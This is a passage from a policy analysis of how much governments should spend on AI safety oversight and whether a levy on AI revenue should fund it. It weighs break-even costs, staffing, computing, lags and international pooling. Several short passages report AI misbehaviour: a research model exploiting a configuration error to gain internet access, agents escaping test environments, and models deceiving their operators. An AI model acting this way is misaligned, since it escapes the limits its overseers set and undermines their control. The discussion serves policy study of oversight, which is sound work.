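The method also applies if AI poses no risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance over the next ten years that someone uses AI to cause a pandemic that kills a million people. That is an expected 1,000 deaths a year, a loss valued at $10 billion. An annual safety budget of $100 million would break even if it cut the chance by a hundredth, from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. A budget of $1 billion would have to cut it by a tenth. A competent testing institute could plausibly achieve the smaller cut by finding one dangerous weakness before a model's release. The larger cut would be hard to achieve through testing alone, though the same work might also prevent cyberattacks and other harm.

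Better estimates of the losses would help. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years made insurers put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. This would give legislators a common set of loss estimates to debate, but would help less with estimating how likely those losses are. RAND's Brian Jackson warns that insurers may struggle to price AI risks, as they did with terrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

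Jackson also argues for preparing for frequent, less serious AI accidents, for example by keeping a way to run power grids and emergency communications without AI. This spending is easier to justify by break-even analysis because it reduces the damage whether or not anyone foresaw the accident. It would probably not come from a testing institute's budget.

### What research usually returns

Public research as a whole has returned several times its cost in benefits to society. Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2023) quotes the economist Ben Jones, who compares the science system to a machine that turns $1 into "$5 or more".

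That average is weak evidence about AI safety. It covers the whole science system, including inventions that companies could sell, whereas much of the benefit of safety research comes from preventing harm. *The Composition of Federal R&D Spending and U.S. Productivity Growth* (Sytsma and Scott, 2026) has the same limitation. It finds that basic research brings the greatest returns of any type of federal research, mainly because the economy then produces more from the same labour and capital. A method that stops a model from deceiving its operators could be extremely valuable without showing up in productivity figures.

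The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) finds in *Research Agenda* that, even for ordinary science, nobody can answer basic questions about what research spending produces, for whom, how soon and compared with what alternative. An AI safety budget will therefore have to begin without a reliable estimate of its rate of return.

Public research could also replace research that companies would have paid for anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) cites medicine, where spending by the National Institutes of Health increased the number of biotechnology patents without driving out private investment. Public and private research may overlap more in AI, because developers need some safety research to make their products reliable. Public money would add most in areas that developers have little reason to fund, such as testing whether their own safeguards fail.

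Some proposals simply name a sum. The New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, wants the federal government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, for uses where failure could be deadly. At $10 million per death prevented, the investment of $300 million a year would have to prevent 30 expected deaths a year to be justified. However, it would support only one technical approach, and would do little for the safety of today's leading models if they continued to use a different one.

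### What other industries' overseers cost

A budget can also be compared with what governments spend on overseeing other industries. The figures below for public money and gambling revenue come from the regulators and governments concerned. AI revenue is Benjamin Todd's figure for OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three revenues are rough estimates, which assume that Americans spend about $500 billion a year on medicines after rebates, that large euro-area banks earn 2.5 per cent of their assets in revenue, and that each of America's 95 reactors sells $400 million of electricity.

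| Industry | Public money | Yearly revenue | Share | Same share of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | $972 million budget, fiscal 2026 | $38 billion | 2.6% | $2.6 billion |
| Gambling, Britain | £120 million levy, from April 2025 | £17.5 billion, year to March 2026 | 0.7% | $700 million |
| Medicines, US | $1.5 billion in company fees, fiscal 2027 | $500 billion | 0.3% | $300 million |
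| Large banks, euro area | €659 million in fees, 2025 | €620 billion | 0.1% | $100 million |
| AI | $99 million for AISI and CAISI, 2026 | $100 billion, annualised, July 2026 | 0.1% | $100 million |

The figures cover different things in each industry. The gambling levy does not pay for ordinary supervision, the drug figure leaves out taxpayers' contribution to the Food and Drug Administration, and the bank figure leaves out most of the cost of national supervisors. AISI and CAISI mainly test models and have no power to license anyone.

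Revenue also means something different in each case. British gambling companies count only what customers lose. If they counted every bet, and customers won back 90 per cent of their stakes, the levy would be 0.07 per cent of revenue instead of 0.7 per cent. The AI revenue is worldwide, while the drug and electricity sales are American. The American regulator's budget would be a larger share of American AI revenue alone.

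The ratio also depends on prices. If drug companies doubled their prices and sold the same medicines, the regulator's budget as a share of their revenue would halve, even though its work hadn't changed. The ratio for nuclear power is near the high end because a reactor earns little compared with the harm it could do, and inspectors have to watch every plant for decades.

The shares in the table come from past disasters, bargaining and habit, not from a calculation of how much safety is worth, so none of them is a target. A regulator with a large share can still fail. But the table does show that an AI safety budget of $300 million to $700 million would be well within what other industries already bear, so a legislature could not reject it as unprecedented.

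### People

Hiring is the first obstacle to spending the money well. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 for each technical employee, $100 million would pay for about 286 people and $1 billion for about 2,860. AISI, one of the most successful public recruiters in the field, has a little over 100 technical staff. The European Commission's platform supervisors recruited 80 people in 2025. At that pace, an office would need about three and a half years to fill 286 posts and almost 36 years to fill 2,860.

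Higher pay would speed up hiring, but the same budget would employ fewer people. IFP's estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, far below what leading AI companies can offer. If a public office paid $600,000 and its other costs stayed the same, each employee would cost about $755,000, and $100 million would pay for 132 people instead of 286. The higher salary might still be worth it if it attracted testers who could find weaknesses that nobody else would.

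Enough people seem to want to work on AI policy. More than 3,700 applied to a policy fellowship programme whose autumn 2026 group works on AI safety, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But the programme also covers other subjects, and people who can draft policy can't necessarily examine how a model works. The figure is therefore better evidence that a supervisor could find analysts and administrators than that a testing laboratory could find technical staff.

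A government can spend money faster through grants than by hiring, because universities and research groups already employ the researchers. ARI describes charitable funding for this kind of research as limited in amount and breadth, which suggests that some good projects lack money. A public fund could probably spend twice the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) without much difficulty, but a fund ten times the project's size would have to attract many researchers from other subjects, and their first projects might not be very good.

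AI agents could relax the limit on staff by doing some of the work, such as reading a model's reasoning. An office would then spend less on salaries and more on computing. It would also need to check that its agents did not overlook faults they shared with the model under test.

### Computing and access

Computing is a small part of the cost of testing a finished model. Research on how to train a safe model can need far more computing, and even a large public budget is small compared with what developers spend on it. Anthropic has recently been spending close to $40 billion a year on computing. At that rate, $100 million would pay for 22 hours and $1 billion for about nine days. Public researchers therefore have to work on smaller models, share public computing centres as AISI does, or persuade developers to run experiments for them.

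Access to models is the limit that more funding does least to remove. Some of the most important tests require a model before its release, or a version without its usual safeguards. If a developer stopped providing these voluntarily, a budget ten times as large would only buy more tests of publicly available models. A law requiring access would cost almost nothing and could be worth more than the extra money.

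More of the existing kinds of test may not be enough, even with access. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. FAS's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence to replace "institutional faith" in AI's high-stakes results. Part of any new budget should therefore go to developing better tests, which takes slow research that may not succeed.

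### What $100 million and $1 billion would buy

A budget of $100 million a year would cover IFP's whole plan for CAISI, which costs up to $84 million, and leave $16 million for research grants. An office that wanted more staff and outside research could divide the money differently:

| | $100 million a year | $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at $350,000 each | 200 people, $70 million | 1,000 people, $350 million |
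| Extra computing | $10 million | $250 million |
| Outside research at $500,000 a grant | 40 grants, $20 million | 800 grants, $400 million |

The smaller office would have about twice AISI's technical staff and could test the leading developers' main models in depth. A country could probably build it in two or three years. It would break even by preventing an expected ten deaths a year, so most people who take AI-assisted pandemics or cyberattacks seriously should find it easy to justify.

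The larger budget would pay for about ten times AISI's technical staff and a grant programme whose annual grants were eleven times the Alignment Project's total. It could support several competing laboratories, repeat important experiments and train safety-focused models much smaller than those of the leading developers. The work would need to prevent a hundred expected deaths a year to justify this spending, which is still a low bar compared with the harms under discussion. The harder problem is making the tenth $100 million nearly as useful as the first.

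An office that received $1 billion at once would probably leave much of it unspent or fund weak projects to use it up. It could start with a budget of $100 million to $200 million and grow by half each year, as long as it filled its posts and outside reviewers found the research good. A budget that started at $150 million would pass $1 billion after five years of this growth.

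## Whether the need for oversight grows in step with the industry

A budget tied to AI revenue stays the right size only if the need for oversight grows about as fast as revenue. Supporters of this rule argue that a bigger industry gives regulators more to inspect and that richer companies are harder to regulate. They also argue that those who create a risk should pay for managing it, and that an automatic rule is more likely to survive changes in political priorities.

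### More to inspect

Faivre and Cen argue that AI companies' activities create the need for oversight, so a tax on them could help oversight keep pace with the technology. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says that if advanced AI development spread beyond a handful of companies, AISI would have to grow significantly to cover it.

AISI's staffing needs would then depend on the number of developers rather than on their sales. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. Five such companies would produce at most ten training runs a year to inspect, whether they sold $10 billion of AI services or $1 trillion.

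That pace already looks out of date, at least for releases. The dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) imply that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was available by June 2026, Fable 5.1 by September and Fable 5.2 by December. But Anthropic's number of new models did not grow about twelvefold in a year, as its revenue did.

Different kinds of oversight grow with different things. Suppose an office spends $100 million a year. AI revenue then triples because people use AI three times as much, while the number of new models grows by half and the number of developers stays the same:

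| Work | Grows with | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | New models | $40 million | $60 million |
| Investigating incidents | Use | $20 million | $60 million |
| Research | Unsolved problems | $30 million | $30 million |
| Supervising companies | Developers | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | | $100 million | $160 million |

The office needs 60 per cent more money, but a fixed-rate levy would give it 200 per cent more. An office that mainly investigated incidents would need a budget much closer to what the levy would raise.

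Finding a way to detect when a model is deceiving its operators costs the same whether a million people use the model or a billion. But the method is worth more when more people use the model, so a bigger industry could justify more research even if no single project costs more.

How much the budget should grow depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. Suppose the harm at stake doubles whenever the industry does. If each doubling of the budget prevents the same fraction of that harm, the best budget also doubles. If each extra $100 million instead prevents half as much harm as the $100 million before it, the best budget rises by only $100 million. Starting from a best budget of $100 million, three doublings of the industry would raise it to $800 million under the first assumption but only $400 million under the second. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth,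 and the harm at stake may not rise with revenue at all.

### Outbidding and out-arguing the regulator

Companies can outbid public bodies for staff. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), AISI offers starting salaries of $49,000 to $74,000 for policy roles, while policy and legal staff in the European offices of leading AI companies earn about $199,000 to $290,000. Senior technical experts in those offices can earn $241,000 to $422,000, and some earn more than $724,000, excluding any shares.

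Closing part of this gap would be fairly cheap. Raising the pay of 50 policy staff from about $62,000 to $245,000 would cost $9 million a year, and if companies then doubled their pay, matching them again would cost another $12 million a year. To keep up, the office's budget would have to grow with the companies' salaries rather than their sales. Government pay rules may be a bigger obstacle than money, and a levy would not change them.

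Companies can also out-argue a regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes their vast lobbying budgets, close ties to decision-makers, and the technical knowledge and legal talent to influence draft rules and then contest what the rules mean in court. A regulator funded at 0.1 per cent of the industry's revenue could never match that spending. It needs enough good lawyers to defend its own decisions, and how many it needs depends on the number and difficulty of the disputes it faces.

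*Law Proofing the Future* also quotes a warning that a regulator's knowledge can quickly become stale as an industry evolves. This is a good reason to spend more when the technology is changing fast, but it can change fast even in a year when sales are flat.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) doubts that most governments can keep up with AI companies, citing the difficulty of retaining experts, adapting to new kinds of models and getting lasting access to companies' private data. It favours mostly private auditors, partly so that no single institution has too much power over AI oversight. A larger public budget would help governments retain experts, but their access to companies' data depends on the law.

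### Who should pay, and for how long

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that companies that develop, deploy or apply AI should pay for outsiders to verify its safety, much as drug companies pay for FDA reviews, but should not choose their evaluator or influence its findings. Faivre and Cen add that AI companies keep the gains from frontier models, while the risk of catastrophe is spread across society and future generations.

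These are good reasons for charging companies instead of taxpayers, but not for making the total grow with sales. Under cost recovery, companies would pay for the office even if its budget never changed. Sales are also a poor measure of the risk each company creates. If fees were proportional to sales, a company that sold $10 billion of translation services would pay ten times as much as one that sold $1 billion of AI hacking tools.

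Faivre and Cen also prefer a dedicated tax because annual appropriations depend on political priorities that could shift. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) similarly includes "substantial, ring-fenced, long-term funding" among its criteria for a capable oversight body. But a law reserving $100 million a year for the office, rising with inflation, would be just as automatic as a share of revenue.

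A levy would not be safe from politics either. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills can need 60 of the 100 senators. This procedure makes a levy easier to create, but a later majority could use it to repeal the levy.

The best argument for letting funding grow with the industry is that legislatures are slow. If they do nothing for five years, an office with a fixed budget may fall far behind the industry, while an office funded by a levy may have too much money. Overfunding is the safer mistake because it wastes a tiny share of companies' revenue, whereas underfunding could mean that nobody finds a dangerous weakness in time.

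### Danger before revenue

A model can become dangerous before anyone pays to use it. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides its safeguards into three stages: research, internal use and external release. Customers pay only after release, so a charge on sales does not reflect risks that arise during research, such as a model gaining internet access.

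OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had already acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. EconoTimes reports that California has also taken OpenAI to court over at least 80 escapes by its AI agents from their test environments.

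The objection is weaker for OpenAI than for a company without customers. A levy on ChatGPT's sales could pay for inspectors to examine OpenAI's unreleased models, if the law gave them access. A start-up that had spent $10 billion on training and sold nothing would pay nothing. A levy can also raise less when a developer delays a release for safety. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, among other models, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and any sales it lost by waiting would have reduced the levy.

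Safety funding may also achieve less if it arrives late. In Gan's model, researchers build up safety knowledge before and during a dangerous period of rapid progress. In one version, developers divert computing worth 11.5 per cent of that period's customer services to safety research early on. This does almost as well as the best rule Gan tested, which could also cut research on new capabilities. A levy on fast-growing revenue, by contrast, raises most of its money late.

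Developers of open-weight models may earn little even after release, but their models are not far behind the best closed ones. Raschka calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on the market. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models could be further behind those.

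Suppose a closed model earns its developer $50 billion, and an open-weight model that matches it a few months later earns $500 million. Funding set at 0.1 per cent of earnings would give a safety office $50 million for the closed model and $500,000 for the open one, although both would need about the same tests. The delay does help the office, because tests on the closed model can warn it about abilities that will soon be free to download.

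### Money that arrives a year late

If a levy is based on past revenue, growth reduces the share of current revenue that companies actually pay:

*share of current revenue = official rate ÷ growth^lag*

Here *growth* is the number by which revenue multiplies each year, and *lag* is the number of years between a sale and the charge on it. If revenue triples every year, a charge of 0.1 per cent on last year's revenue is only 0.033 per cent of this year's. When revenue rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the office receives $100 million instead of $300 million. With an official rate of 0.1 per cent, the share depends on growth and lag like this:

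| Yearly change in revenue | Three-month lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 0.119% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Grows by 4% | 0.099% | 0.096% | 0.092% |
| Doubles | 0.084% | 0.05% | 0.025% |
| Triples | 0.076% | 0.033% | 0.011% |
| Grows twelvefold | 0.054% | 0.008% | 0.0007% |

The two-year column is realistic if the office needs another year to hire people once it has the money. The top row shows the opposite problem. When revenue halves, companies pay twice the intended share when they can least afford it.

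The lag matters only if the office's work has grown too. Legislators could make up for the lag by setting the rate at 0.3 per cent, but if revenue then stopped growing, the office would collect three times as much as they intended. Averaging revenue over the previous three years protects the office from one bad year but lengthens the lag. If revenue triples every year, 0.1 per cent of that average is about 0.016 per cent of current revenue.

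### When revenue falls, or the regulator slows it

Revenue can also fall sharply while the models remain in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and its developer promised to publish the model's weights within two weeks (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If Anthropic halved its prices to compete and its customers used the same number of tokens, its levy would halve even though its models were doing as much work. Customers who switched to running a downloaded model themselves might stop contributing to the levy altogether.

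Such competition does not make a collapse inevitable. DeepSeek's open-weight V3 had almost caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, on an average of four benchmarks calculated by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The revenue of the leading closed developers still grew enormously afterwards.

If revenue did fall from $100 billion to $40 billion, a levy of 0.1 per cent would pay for 114 technical staff instead of 286, at IFP's estimate of their cost. The office might also have more work, because struggling companies could cut their own safety teams or sell their models to less careful buyers.

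An office funded by a levy on the industry's revenue also loses money if it slows the industry's growth. If revenue triples every year and a new safety rule sets the industry back by six months, revenue will be 42 per cent lower than without the rule, and so will the levy. The gap will remain at 42 per cent for as long as revenue keeps tripling every year. This is a serious objection, because bank examiners appear to have been more lenient towards banks that paid them more.

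### One industry and many governments

AI companies sell worldwide, but each regulator works for one country. If 20 countries each charged companies 0.1 per cent of their worldwide revenue, the companies would pay 2 per cent in total and might have to go through 20 versions of the same test. If each country charged 0.1 per cent only on sales to its own customers, the total would stay at 0.1 per cent but would be split into small amounts. A country whose customers accounted for 2 per cent of $100 billion in worldwide sales would raise $2 million, enough for about six technical staff.

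Each country also gains from testing that others pay for. Suppose an extra $10 million of testing would prevent $3 million of harm in each of ten countries. No country would pay for it alone, but if all ten split the cost, each would spend $1 million to avoid $3 million of harm. National levies would therefore tend to raise too little for work that benefits everyone, even if each country chose a sensible rate for itself.

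### Possible remedies

A minimum budget funded from general taxation would remove much of the danger from falling revenue. It would also fund inspectors before a new model earned anything. While the levy raised less than this minimum, the office would lose no money by slowing the industry, but once the levy raised more, the office would again have a financial reason not to slow it. The minimum would also last only as long as legislators were willing to fund it.

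A reserve fund would spare taxpayers some of that cost. If the levy raised $200 million a year and the office spent $150 million, it could save $150 million in three years. That would cover the shortfall for about 16 months if the levy then fell to $40 million a year. But the fund would start empty, so it could not help with a danger that came early. A large balance would also give politicians an excuse to suspend the charge, and Congress has repeatedly let the American charge on oil lapse.

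Officials could remove most of the time lag by charging companies on forecast revenue and correcting the bill later. If they expected $250 billion and companies earned $300 billion, the office would get $250 million on time and another $50 million the next year. If the forecast were too high, the office would have to return money it might already have spent. Quarterly payments on actual sales would be simpler. With revenue tripling every year, they would bring in 0.076 per cent of current revenue, compared with 0.033 per cent from a charge on the previous year's revenue.

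Neither change would reach models that earn nothing. To cover them, the charge has to depend on something other than sales. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax meant to pay for oversight could be based on the activity that creates the need for it, such as frontier training or high-risk uses. For example, developers could pay $5 million for each frontier model they trained, released or not, plus 0.05 per cent of revenue. Twenty models and $100 billion in revenue would raise $150 million. If revenue fell to $40 billion, the office would still receive $120 million.

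Such a charge would also track the amount of testing needed more closely than revenue does. But a government would struggle to collect anything from a foreign developer that published its model online and sold nothing in the country. An American or European office might therefore have to use money from other developers or taxpayers to test models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which comes from China.

The office's interest in the industry's growth is harder to remove. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that a separate public body approve the budget and fees of the fund that pays for verification, as the SEC does for the American regulator of company auditors. That body could stop an office from losing money after a strict decision. But officials would then be deciding the budget again, which the formula was meant to avoid.

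Pooled international funding could prevent duplicate tests and give small countries access to a large laboratory. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that international monitoring of AI systems that might escape human control needs money from outside the United States and Britain. It argues for philanthropic money, preferably fully independent of the companies being monitored, and warns that company gifts routed through foundations create the same dependence as direct gifts. A compulsory levy would create less dependence, because a company cannot withdraw it. However, if most of the money came from American developers, the US government could threaten to stop passing it on.

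A country could also refuse to contribute and still benefit from the tests. Members could keep their results from it, but hiding a warning about a dangerous model could put their own citizens at risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the latest AI chips conditional on taking part in a regulatory scheme. Governments could extend that condition to paying into a common fund. This would put pressure on countries that want to train frontier models, but much less on those that only use them.
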